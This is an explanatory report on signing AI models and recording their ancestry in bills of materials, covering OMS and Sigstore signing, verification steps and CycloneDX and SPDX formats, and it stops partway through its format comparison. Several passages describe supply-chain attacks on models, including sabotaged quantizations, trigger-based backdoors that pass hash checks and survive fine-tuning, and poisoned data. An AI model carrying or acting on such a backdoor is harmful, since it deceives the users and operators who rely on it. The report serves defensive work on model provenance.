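# Signed model provenance and AI bills of materials

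## What are signed models and AI bills of materials for?

A signed model is an AI model that its publisher releases with a digital signature. Anyone who downloads the model's files can use the signature to check who signed them and whether they have changed since. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, including the models it is based on, its training data and the software it needs. Both ideas come from ordinary software, where developers have long signed programs and listed their components. They matter most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, alter and republish.

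The team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the sites where models are shared gave no sign that an upload matched what its trainers had intended, and no way to trace it back to them. They were announcing a signing tool, so they had a reason to stress this gap, but there is evidence for it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), which Maruseac co-wrote, collects reports of uploaders posing as well-known organisations, more than a hundred pieces of malware on one site, and 1,681 leaked access tokens that could have let a stranger publish under someone else's name.

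### Base models and their derivatives

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, stored in one or more large files. A hub is a site that stores and distributes these files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, descend from one another. Training a large model from scratch costs far more than changing an existing one, so many publishers start from someone else's base model and release a derivative of it.

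Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four ways of deriving a model from existing ones, including fine-tuning, adapters and merging. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, such as medical notes, and changes the existing weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the user loads with the base model. The base model's files stay byte-for-byte identical, but the pair may behave quite differently from the base model alone. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each pair or group of corresponding weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes every mainstream merging method as linear or nearly linear.

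Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. In a common version, the software groups the weights into blocks and stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scale for each block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives only an approximation of the original weight, because rounding loses information.

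Model families grow quickly through these four operations. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those fine-tunes had descendants. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. They attributed 16.4% of these downloads to a single account that repackages other developers' models, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

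### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash reliably identifies the file's exact content. It can't show how similar two models are, because models that differ in a single weight have unrelated hashes.

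To sign files, a publisher needs a private key and a matching public key. The signing software hashes the files into a short digest and applies the private key to it, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for Sigstore, a signing system that began in open-source software. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that whoever held the private key signed exactly those files. Google (2025) likens this to code signing, which identifies a program's producer. A signature also exposes tampering to people who check it, so Google's claim that code signing prevents tampering after publication is a little strong. Meiklejohn and colleagues present their own scheme as a way of detecting misbehaviour.

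A signature covers only the exact files that were signed. Fine-tuning or quantizing a signed model produces new files with new hashes, which the original signature does not cover. Adding a separate adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged, so their signature still verifies, but it does not cover the adapter.

### Four parties and one name

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Lab A trains a base model called Larch and signs it. Company B fine-tunes Larch on commercial contracts and publishes the result as Larch-Contracts. Volunteer C quantizes B's model to 4 bits so that it fits on a cheap graphics card, and uploads the result. Host D downloads C's file and sells access to it over the internet under the name "larch-contracts". D's customers type in questions and read answers without ever seeing a file.

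Here is what a customer of D cannot tell from the name:

- Whether D is running C's file at all. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a host might serve in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a different fine-tune, or something unrelated. Outsiders can sometimes catch this. In tests on a small Qwen model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimated that about 72 queries would expose a host that answered one query in ten from a 4-bit copy instead of the 16-bit original. That was with a prompt that left the answers plenty of room to vary. With a more constrained prompt the signal hardly rose above the false-alarm rate.
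- Whether C's file really came from B's weights, and whether C did anything to them besides rounding. C could sign the file, but as Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out, a dishonest quantizer can sign a sabotaged file just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. They add that people who run models on their own machines typically run a quantized file, which usually comes from a third party and not from the provider who signed the original.
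- Whether B started from Larch. On Hugging Face the uploader may fill in a field that names the base model. The field is optional, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that it is also unverified.
- What B trained on and how B tested the result. B may describe both in a model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model, but readers have to take the card at face value.
- Whether "B" is B. Anyone can open an account with a similar name.

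A valid signature from A on the original Larch files settles none of these.

### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, sorts the statements that a publisher could usefully sign into integrity claims, provenance claims and generic property claims. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives a template for each, and all three templates end in the same words, "as attested by identity A". (That A stands for any signer, not for the lab in the example.) For company B the three might look like this:

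| Kind of claim | What B signs | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Larch-Contracts consists of the files with these hashes | Hash the downloaded files and compare |
| Provenance | B made these files by fine-tuning lab A's release, with this hash, on this set of contracts | Repeat the fine-tuning from the same inputs, or find trustworthy evidence of how it ran |
| Generic property | These files score 81% on this contract-reading test | Run the test again, if B has published it |

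The first two kinds are familiar from ordinary software. CoSAI adds the third because inspecting a model's files reveals little about its behaviour. The provenance claim is often harder for a stranger to check than the third kind. Confirming a score on a public test takes some computing time, but to confirm that B began with Larch and used only those contracts, a stranger needs the contracts, B's settings and a process that gives the same result twice.

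CoSAI concedes that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If B signs the figure of 81%, the signature establishes who stated it and which files it describes, but the figure may still be wrong.

A bill of materials consists mostly of provenance claims, with some property claims. A signature identifies its author; otherwise, anybody with access to the page could have written or edited it. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIBOMs as a way to track direct dependencies, so C's list would name B's model, and a reader would also need B's list to get back to Larch. Many ancestries are longer than these two steps. Hong and colleagues mapped 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 distinct dependencies, some of them nine steps back. They count 13 kinds of dependency, several of which pass on no weights. For example,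 one model may write another's training data, filter it, or rate the answers from which the other learns. If B had used a rival's chatbot to draft its practice contracts, that chatbot would also belong in Larch-Contracts' ancestry, but comparing hashes would not reveal it.

### Whom to believe

CoSAI's scheme is based on the claimant model, which describes situations in which one party acts on another's word. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for software that keeps tamper-evident public logs, names four roles. A claimant makes a signed claim. A believer relies on it to do something they would not do if it were false. A verifier can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter takes action if the verifier reports that it is false. Claims must be falsifiable, and a reader must be able to tell what is being claimed from the signed statement alone.

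The last two roles are easy to leave unfilled. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of an imaginary phone maker, PhoneCo, which worries that a thief will steal its signing key and send out malicious updates. PhoneCo starts to log a signed entry for every update, and its phones install only updates that appear in the log. A thief with the key can write log entries too, so the log is useful only once PhoneCo's security team checks it for releases it does not recognise, which only PhoneCo can do. An outside company examines the updates for malware. Then somebody has to act on what they find, by changing the keys, telling the press or levying a fine.

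In the Larch example, B is a claimant. C is a believer when it downloads B's files and becomes a claimant when it publishes the 4-bit version. B can watch for files that somebody else has signed in its name, but nobody in the example is responsible for verifying that C's file is a faithful quantization of B's, or for acting as arbiter. For the simpler case of a signed checksum, *Claimant model*, from another log project, Sigsum, states that there is no official arbiter and adds, "Invalidated claims would affect reputation."

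CoSAI relies on much the same sanction. The consumer decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature, and later trusts that signer less if a claim turns out to be false. CoSAI also says that consumers can believe an attestation's contents once the signature checks out. This is sound advice only for consumers who had good grounds to trust the signer, because a signature on false claims also verifies. CoSAI suggests that hubs may independently check for false claims, but does not require them to.

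Reputation is therefore the consumer's reason for believing a claimant and, without an arbiter, also the claimant's main reason for telling the truth. According to Trillian's documentation, a consumer might reasonably act on a claim before checking it when the stakes are low and the claimant has a good reputation, but should want more verification as the possible loss grows.

### Verifiable and separable reputation

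Reputation here means what others expect of a model or its maker, based on a past record tied to an identity. Suppose D's service keeps omitting the liability cap from contract summaries, and customers begin to say Larch is unreliable. They may be right, but their complaint combines two questions that need different evidence.

A reputation is verifiable if somebody can tie a record of conduct to the exact file in use. Test results and complaints about "Larch" are hard to use because the name covers A's original, B's fine-tune, C's 4-bit copy and whatever else D may have loaded at the time. If each report cited a hash, and D could prove which file it was running, a customer could look up the history of only that file. Hashes and integrity claims provide most of this link until the file is behind D's service, where the customer can't inspect it.

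The other is who deserves the credit or the blame. A reputation is separable if people can assign each to the right party in a line of descent. The missing liability caps could come from A's original training, B's choice of contracts, C's rounding or the way D runs the model. The last person to change the weights is not always at fault. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers planted hidden vulnerabilities in Qwen and Llama models and found that they survived fine-tuning. Credit is also hard to assign. When somebody downloads a derivative, Longpre and colleagues could count the download for the account that published it or for the developer of the base model. They call both choices valid and use the second for some of their analyses. Such a convention is adequate for counting downloads, but a customer who has lost money over a missing clause needs to know which of the four to complain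 to.

Either property can exist without the other. If only C signs, and D proves that it runs C's file, customers can build up an accurate record of that file without knowing whether A or B caused the fault. Conversely, a researcher with copies of all three models could run the same contract through each, find that the cap first goes missing in B's version, and so clear A and C. D's customers would then know that B caused the fault in Larch-Contracts, but not whether they had been using Larch-Contracts.

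## How is a model signed, and what does a valid signature prove?

A user's software can verify a signature only if it hashes the same things in the same way as the publisher's software, so publishers and users need a common format. CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as one file, separate from the model, that lists the model's files with a hash of each. A single digital signature covers the whole list.

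### From three files to one signature

Suppose lab A's release of Larch consists of three files. The largest holds Larch's 7 billion weights and takes up 14 GB. A configuration file gives the dimensions of the network, and a tokenizer file contains the rules for splitting text into the units the model processes.

A's signing tool first hashes each file. It can hash sections of a very large file separately, so that several processor cores can share the work. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the reference tool for OMS, gives a default section size of 1 GB. With sections of that size, Larch's weights would yield 14 hashes.

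The tool then collects the file names and hashes in a manifest, which it writes as an in-toto statement. The in-toto framework records what people and machines did to a piece of software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. Another field gives the type of claim, so that software can interpret it.

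Sources differ on where OMS puts the list of file paths and hashes. Sigstore's documentation for the tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes the list as part of the subject, while a tutorial, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, describes a list in the predicate and one extra digest for the whole model. Either way, the signature covers every path and hash. CoSAI considers the extra digest useful because other supply-chain documents can refer to the model by that single value.

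Before signing, the tool puts the manifest into a fixed, canonical layout, because the same list in another order would be a different string of bytes and would need a different signature. The tool then signs the statement and packs it with the signature in an envelope, using a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that without the envelope, A would have to publish the two as separate files.

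The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. A publishes the bundle next to the model, by default as "model.sig", without changing the three model files. CoSAI considered putting signatures inside the model files instead, but that would have required adapting a growing number of file formats.

### Why one signature covers the set

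If A had signed each of the three files separately, all three signatures could be valid even for a combination that A never released, such as this year's weights with last year's tokenizer. Red Hat raises this objection to per-file signing, and CoSAI adds that users would have more signatures to fetch and check.

A publisher could also pack the whole release into one archive and sign that, as operating-system makers have long done with installation images. But anyone who needed only part of the release would still have to download and hash all of it. With the manifest, if a hub offers the same weights in two file formats, a user can check only the format they will load.

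Red Hat also complains that, with a single archive, a small edit forces the publisher to sign everything again. OMS only partly avoids this problem. If A edits Larch's configuration file, the manifest changes and A has to sign again, but in principle A doesn't have to rehash the 14 GB of weights.

### Signing with a login

The traditional way to sign is with a private key that the publisher keeps for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign malicious files in the publisher's name until somebody notices. Sigstore's "keyless" signing still uses a key, but only for a moment. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the exchange, which for lab A would go like this:

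1. A's release engineer runs the signing command and logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The login provider issues a token that states who has logged in.
2. The tool creates a new key pair and presents the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the new public key to the engineer's identity. It stays valid just long enough to sign one model.
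3. The tool signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
4. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log, and receives a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The tool stores the certificate, the signature and the proof in the bundle.

A build system can do all this without a person. Its identity is something like the address of one workflow file on one branch of a code repository, which gives more information about how A released the model than an employee's email address does.

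The proof of inclusion is small because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. Rekor hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier combines them in order and compares the result with the root hash that the log has signed. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, and the proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, just under a kilobyte.

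Somebody who downloads Larch a year later can still verify A's signature, even though the certificate expired within minutes. The verifier only has to know whether A signed while the certificate was valid, and the bundle contains a timestamp that shows this. If a thief recovered A's discarded key next month, they could make signatures with it, but they could not get an honest timestamp from the few minutes when the certificate was valid.

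An insider who can use the company's signing identity, or an outsider who takes over the engineer's account, will get a valid certificate. The log makes the signature visible but doesn't prevent it, so Sigstore's claim that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is too strong. In its documentation, Sigstore more cautiously advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity. In October 2025 the project was still developing a tool to do this.

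OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates. The methods differ mainly in what can go wrong for A and in what a verifier has to find out beforehand.

| Method | What A has to protect | What the verifier needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The login account or build system | A's identity and login provider |
| Bare key | The private key, for as long as A uses it | A's public key |
| Certificate from a company or public authority | The private key that goes with the certificate | The authority's root certificate |

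Keys and certificates suit organisations that already have a signing department and don't want a public log. These organisations can keep the private key on a hardware device. Companies that prefer Sigstore can run a private copy. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF working group on AI, recommended Sigstore in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, because signers don't have to look after keys or worry about revoking them. He described the traditional methods as a stopgap for organisations that haven't adopted Sigstore yet.

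When a model is signed with a bare key, the bundle includes the public key. A verifier who used that copy would accept anyone's signature, since a forger can include their own key. The reference tool therefore requires the user to supply the expected key.

### What the verifier computes

Company B downloads Larch and its signature. B's engineer gives the verification command the folder, the signature file, the identity she expects and the login provider behind it. The tool checks that Sigstore issued the certificate to that identity, that the log contains the signing event, and that the signature matches the manifest. These checks are quick because they don't involve the 14 GB of weights. Then the tool hashes the three files on B's disk and compares the hashes with those in the signed manifest.

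Now suppose that somebody has changed one byte of the weights on the way. With invented and shortened hashes, the comparison might look like this:

| File | Hash in A's manifest | Hash on B's disk |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 3fa1…c20e | 3fa1…c20e |
| Tokenizer | 77b9…05d4 | 77b9…05d4 |
| Weights | 9c07…ae61 | e41d…7b38 |

Verification fails even if only one of a model's 7 billion weights is different. The result is the same whether the download was damaged or someone deliberately sabotaged the model. Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed and verified a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2, a model with 2 billion weights, then deleted the configuration file and tried again. This time the tool reported a signature mismatch.

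An attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then A's signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the altered manifest wouldn't help, because the certificate would show the attacker's identity and B's engineer has asked for A's. But the attacker can delete the signature file. B then has an unsigned model, and the attack succeeds if B is willing to run one.

Volunteer C's 4-bit file can't pass this check, however carefully C made it, because B's fine-tuning and C's rounding have changed the bytes that A signed. Expanding the weights to 16 bits again wouldn't restore the original bytes. Even saving exactly the same weights in another file format changes the hash.

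When a file fails verification against A's signature, B learns that it is not the file A signed, but not whether the file is any good. C can publish and sign a manifest of its own files. A user who expects C's identity will then get a valid result, but that result does not depend on A's signature. Linking the two signatures requires another signed statement describing how A's files became C's.

### What a valid signature proves

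If verification succeeds, B knows that someone who controlled A's signing identity signed this list of files, and that the files on B's disk match it. With Sigstore, B also knows roughly when the list was signed.

The signer may have been deceived or malicious. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of xz-utils, a widely used compression program that shipped with a backdoor in 2024. Its signatures didn't protect users because the attacker had manipulated the person who held the signing key.

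Somebody may also have altered the model before A signed it. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's internal models. If an insider tampers with Larch's weights a week before publication, and A signs only on the day of publication, A will sign the tampered version. CoSAI therefore advises publishers to sign as early as possible after training, and considers another attestation at publication worthwhile. If both attestations list the same hashes, nobody changed the files in between.

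A valid signature also does not rule out a backdoor added during training. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen, and its files hash and verify like any others. Maruseac pointed out in the podcast that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. Even running it may not reveal a backdoor if no test contains the trigger. A hash comparison cannot establish whether a model is safe or accurate, or whether its data was sourced honestly.

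A valid signature lets users verify which files a model's trainer released. If the trainer also signs a claim about how the model was trained, the signature shows only that the trainer made that claim. Sigstore's documentation says users can "check for themselves that these claims are true" without having to trust the trainer, but this applies only to claims about which files the trainer released.

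Meiklejohn and colleagues worry about malware and other malicious replacements, and about models trained with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on poisoned or restricted data. To help address both problems, they propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of the datasets they used. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sums up the argument as an analogy with software packages, for which signing and provenance attestations are established countermeasures.

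The analogy works well for replaced models, since a hash function works the same way on code and weights. It is weaker for training. Users can often check a software package by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that randomness in training and hardware-specific optimisations complicate any such check on a model. It also finds that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind attestations about training data to the finished model. Publishers can adopt the signing part of the proposal now, but the part about datasets needs tools that OMS does not yet provide.

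### Can a malicious distributor still do harm?

CoSAI claims that with model signing, the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model "is completely eliminated". If B's engineer knows A's identity and checks all three files against it, even a malicious hub carrying Larch can't change a byte without her noticing. As McCann observes, a file uploaded to two different registries carries identical signatures, so she can't tell from the signature which registry it came from, but she doesn't need to know that to detect a change.

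A signature is useful only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that some producers sign their models, but that enforcement is still manual when a server downloads one in Kubernetes, software that companies use to run services across many machines. An add-on from the Sigstore project can run an OMS check before a model starts, but only if an operator has labelled the job for it.

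For users who don't want to run the check themselves, OpenSSF's alternative is to let the hub do it and display a "verified" badge. This is convenient and protects against tampering before the upload, but not against a malicious hub, which can display the badge on anything. Users also depend on the checking software. According to Sigstore's release notes, the command-line tool in version 1.0 could report success after a signature had failed verification, a bug fixed in version 1.0.1.

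B's engineer also has to know which signer identity to expect. The tool has a default signing method but no default for verification because, according to its documentation, no sensible one exists. If she copies A's identity from the model's page on the hub, a malicious hub can list its own identity there and re-sign the altered files, which will then pass every check. She needs to get A's identity from somewhere the hub doesn't control, such as A's website or a contract.

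Finally, she must check every file that affects the model's behaviour. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) warn in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that protecting only the weights leaves a gap, because configuration files and the scripts around a model also shape what users see. OMS can list everything in the folder, but it also makes partial checks easy. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added an option to ignore files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. This is useful for somebody who keeps notes alongside a model, but with it on, a successful result no longer covers the whole folder.

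Even when all these conditions hold, a hub can do some harm by withholding A's latest release and handing out an older one that A signed but that has a known flaw. Other security systems address this separately. McCann describes The Update Framework, a system for software updates, as checking that a download is current as well as authentic. B can't learn from an OMS signature that a newer Larch exists. CoSAI's claim about alteration still holds here, but its further statement that distributors cannot harm the trust between producer and consumer does not.

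### Checking a model as it loads

Even a careful check at download can't detect later changes to the file, which may sit on a company's disk for months, within reach of employees and intruders. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time somebody uses the model, including to make another model. This takes time with large models, and some operators will be tempted to skip it.

*Sentry*, by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, measured how long hashing takes and tried to make it faster. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the same rate, hashing Larch's 14 GB would take about 42 seconds on every start. Conventional hashing also requires the model to pass through the computer's main memory, whereas some servers now load models from storage straight into the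 memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run them.

Sentry therefore hashes the weights on the GPU, after they arrive there. An ordinary hash function processes a file in order, with each step depending on the one before, so it makes poor use of a GPU's ability to run thousands of operations at once. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree, the same structure that Rekor uses. It then compares the root of the tree with the signed value.

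A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, which complicates signing. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying them into one continuous block first, which was simple but needed as much extra memory as the model itself. Their best method leaves the layers in place, and each thread uses a lookup table to find where to read. For GPT2-XL, a model of about 8.6 GB, this method needed 54 MB of extra memory.

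Hashing in place was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the baseline on an ordinary processor. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function than SHA-256. That speedup reduces a job of at most 26 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. The speedup with SHA-256 was smaller, at most 30-fold, because modern processors have special circuits for it. Signing added about 9 milliseconds when the payload held a single digest.

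Sentry can also record a separate hash for each layer. If B had frozen some of Larch's layers during fine-tuning, an auditor could confirm that those layers had not changed. Hashing each layer separately was usually slower, especially for a model with many small layers, but the signing step still took no more than 38 milliseconds.

The same approach works for training data. Sentry hashes each batch as it loads and keeps a running total for each data provider, using a hash that does not depend on the order of the items. Training software can therefore shuffle data from several providers and still check every provider's signature at the end. Authentication took 13% of the data-loading time on a small image dataset, compared with 41% on the ordinary processor, and 5% on a text dataset, compared with 76%.

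These speed-ups probably overstate the GPU's advantage somewhat, because the baseline hashed sequentially, while OMS can already split large files and hash the sections in parallel on an ordinary processor. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the software runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

Sentry hashes weights in memory, while OMS hashes files on disk, so lab A would have to sign Sentry's values as well for B to use them. Sentry's model hash covers only the weights, so B would still need to check the configuration and tokenizer files separately. The design also assumes that the machine doing the check is secure, because an intruder who controls that machine can switch the check off.

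### What OMS can carry so far

The reference tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 in October. Some early adopters had already used a test signature format in production, so Sigstore's developers had to reproduce its behaviour "bug for bug" to keep the old signatures verifiable. In July 2026, Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon.

OMS does not yet support claims about where a model came from. When Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025, they described an optional section for annotations but marked it as awaiting support. The documentation for version 1.1.1 and Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a preview edition of the tool that can already sign container images, both describe storing model-card information in the signature "in the future".

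According to Maruseac, an OMS file can hold only one predicate, so a publisher who wanted to attest a test score, or that model B is a quantization of model A, would need another file for each statement. After many transformations, a model might come with a few weight files and tens of attestation files. His group wants version 2 to hold all the statements in a single file, and he called this a blocker for that release. One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line, but then somebody could delete a line without affecting the others.

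In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, project contributor ralphbean argues against making the model's signature cover the other statements. People add attestations throughout a model's life, for example after a security scan, and each addition to a shared file would invalidate the original signature. He proposes signing each statement separately and letting users guard against deletions by refusing any model that lacks the attestations they require. This is compatible with Maruseac's single file as long as each line has its own signature. Until the format changes, publishers who want to state a model's ancestry in machine-readable form have to use a separate document.

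## What do AI bills of materials record about where a model came from?

AI bills of materials extend the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the libraries and other components in a program. Developers borrowed the idea from manufacturers, who list the parts of their products. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, a company with good SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that library. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) lists three main SBOM formats. Two of them, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models.

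An SBOM mostly records that one thing contains another, which works for a library because its code ends up in the finished program. But Larch-Contracts doesn't contain Larch in the same sense, because fine-tuning may have changed every weight. Nor does it contain the contracts that B trained it on. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, the older formats couldn't meaningfully describe datasets, fine-tuned models or the steps between them. Model cards could, but they often left out the software around the model. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0*, a 2025 guide to one of the extended formats, therefore adds algorithms and data collection methods to the usual list of libraries and licences.

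### CycloneDX

CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a foundation for software security, and has covered machine learning since version 1.5. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7 and is the second edition of ECMA-424. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, still uses version 1.7, although the CycloneDX community plans "significant improvements" to the part on model cards.

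CycloneDX treats everything in an inventory as a component, and a model has the component type "machine-learning-model". The guide's main example is Qwen-7B. Its entry lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier, and identifies the model by a package URL, or purl, a standard identifier that here combines the hub, account, repository and commit (one saved state of the repository). Models often lack ordinary version numbers, so the commit hash also serves as the version. The inventory's author can list each file as its own component, nested under the model, and declare the list complete. If a repository contains several quantizations, each file gets its own purl, so C's 4-bit file would have a separate entry from an 8-bit one.

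A commit hash identifies a version of the whole repository, not just the weights. If lab A fixes a typo in Larch's documentation, the commit hash changes even though the weights don't. Someone who has only the weights file also can't compute the commit hash from it. To compare a bill with the manifest in an OMS signature, a reader needs the hashes of the individual files. A component has a field for these, but it is optional.

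The model card object divides the usual page of documentation into fields. One group covers the model's task, architecture, training approach and datasets, and another covers test results, with confidence intervals if available. A third is for intended users, limitations, ethical risks and energy use. B could describe its contracts in the model card, which the guide suggests for private data, or list them as a separate component and refer to it.

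Ancestry goes into the pedigree object, which Ecma International defines as data on how somebody created or altered a piece of software. It contains a list of ancestors, each of which is a full component with the same fields as any other. For Larch-Contracts, the relevant part of B's bill might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
"component": {
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
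  "name": "Larch-Contracts",
  "publisher": "Company B",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b27e…91d0" } ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [ {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Larch",
      "publisher": "Lab A",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/lab-a/larch@51c8…3fe7",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c07…ae61" } ]
    } ],
    "notes": "Fine-tuned on commercial contracts"
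  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "contracts" } ] }
  }
}
```

The hash under "ancestors" is the one that A's signed manifest gives for Larch's weights, so a reader can tell exactly which file B means. The format doesn't require this hash, and the official examples omit it. In the guide's example of a fine-tune, the entry for the parent, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, has a name, a publisher and a purl, but no commit or hash, so it would look the same if Meta replaced the files in that repository. A shorter example from CycloneDX, for an invented speech model, gives the parent a version number and links to the parent's own bill, but also has no hash.

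A pedigree identifies the parent, and a separate object called formulation describes how the model was made. B would first list what it used, such as a software container, a version of the PyTorch training library and a type of GPU. It would then describe the training as a workflow of tasks, each with inputs, steps and outputs. Ecma International distinguishes a declared formula, which somebody could follow to reproduce the result, from an observed one, which records what happened. B could also keep the formulation in a separate manufacturing bill and show it only to auditors, while leaving the pedigree open to everybody.

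### SPDX

SPDX, short for System Package Data Exchange, is a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0 added its first fields for AI in April 2024, and version 3.0.1 followed in December (SPDX, 2024). The Object Management Group, a standards consortium, published version 3.0 as a formal specification in March 2025, and ISO/IEC has a draft that would update the international SPDX standard to version 3. By February 2026, the project had published a release candidate of version 3.1 online.

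An SPDX document is a graph in which relationships connect elements such as models, datasets and companies. SPDX divides its vocabulary into nine profiles. Only the Core profile is mandatory, so an SPDX bill of materials can be valid without including any information about AI.

The AI profile describes a model in an element called an AIPackage. Its fields cover the type of model, how it was trained, its settings and test scores, its limitations, a safety risk assessment and its energy consumption. The Dataset profile has fields for how the supplier collected and processed the data, its size, known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

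Few of these fields are mandatory. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which appears to be based on a draft of version 3.0, lists five mandatory fields for a model: the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. It lists six for a dataset. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile also require each model to have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence, and the same rule applies to datasets. The concluded licence is the one that the bill's author believes applies, which may differ from the one the supplier declared.

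The mandatory items for a model do not include a hash, a parent model or a training dataset. The SPDX AI Working Group's website shows a minimal example for a program that detects the sentiment of a text. The entry gives energy use per inference and a test score of 0.4669192, but does not record what the model was derived from. It also lacks a supplier and a release time, two of the five fields on nd-crane's list.

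Relationships carry the lineage. For training and test data there are the types "trainedOn" and "testedOn", which SPDX recommends over a more general type for data files. For parents there is "ancestorOf". SPDX's *Individual* entry for this type, from an older version of the standard, explains that the ancestor has the same lineage but came earlier, like an original file that somebody later modified. In SPDX, B's statement might look like this, without the dates and some of the identifiers that the format also requires:

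```json
{ "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:larch",
  "name": "Larch",
  "verifiedUsing": [ { "type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256",
                       "hashValue": "9c07…ae61" } ] },
{ "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:larch-contracts",
  "name": "Larch-Contracts",
  "ai_informationAboutTraining": "Fine-tuned from Larch" },
{ "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:larch",
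  "relationshipType": "ancestorOf",
  "to": [ "urn:example:larch-contracts" ] },
{ "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:larch-contracts",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "to": [ "urn:example:contracts" ],
  "completeness": "complete" }
```

The last line records B's claim that it used no other training data. SPDX makes this field optional, so if B leaves it out, readers can't tell whether the contracts were all of the training data or only some of it.

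B could record more by using the Build profile. SPDX designed it for the step that turns source code into a program, and it has fields for the configuration and its hash, the parameters, and the start and end times. B could treat its fine-tuning run as a build, with Larch and the contracts as inputs and Larch-Contracts as the output.

### What each format can express about a parent

The two formats can express much the same things about Larch-Contracts:

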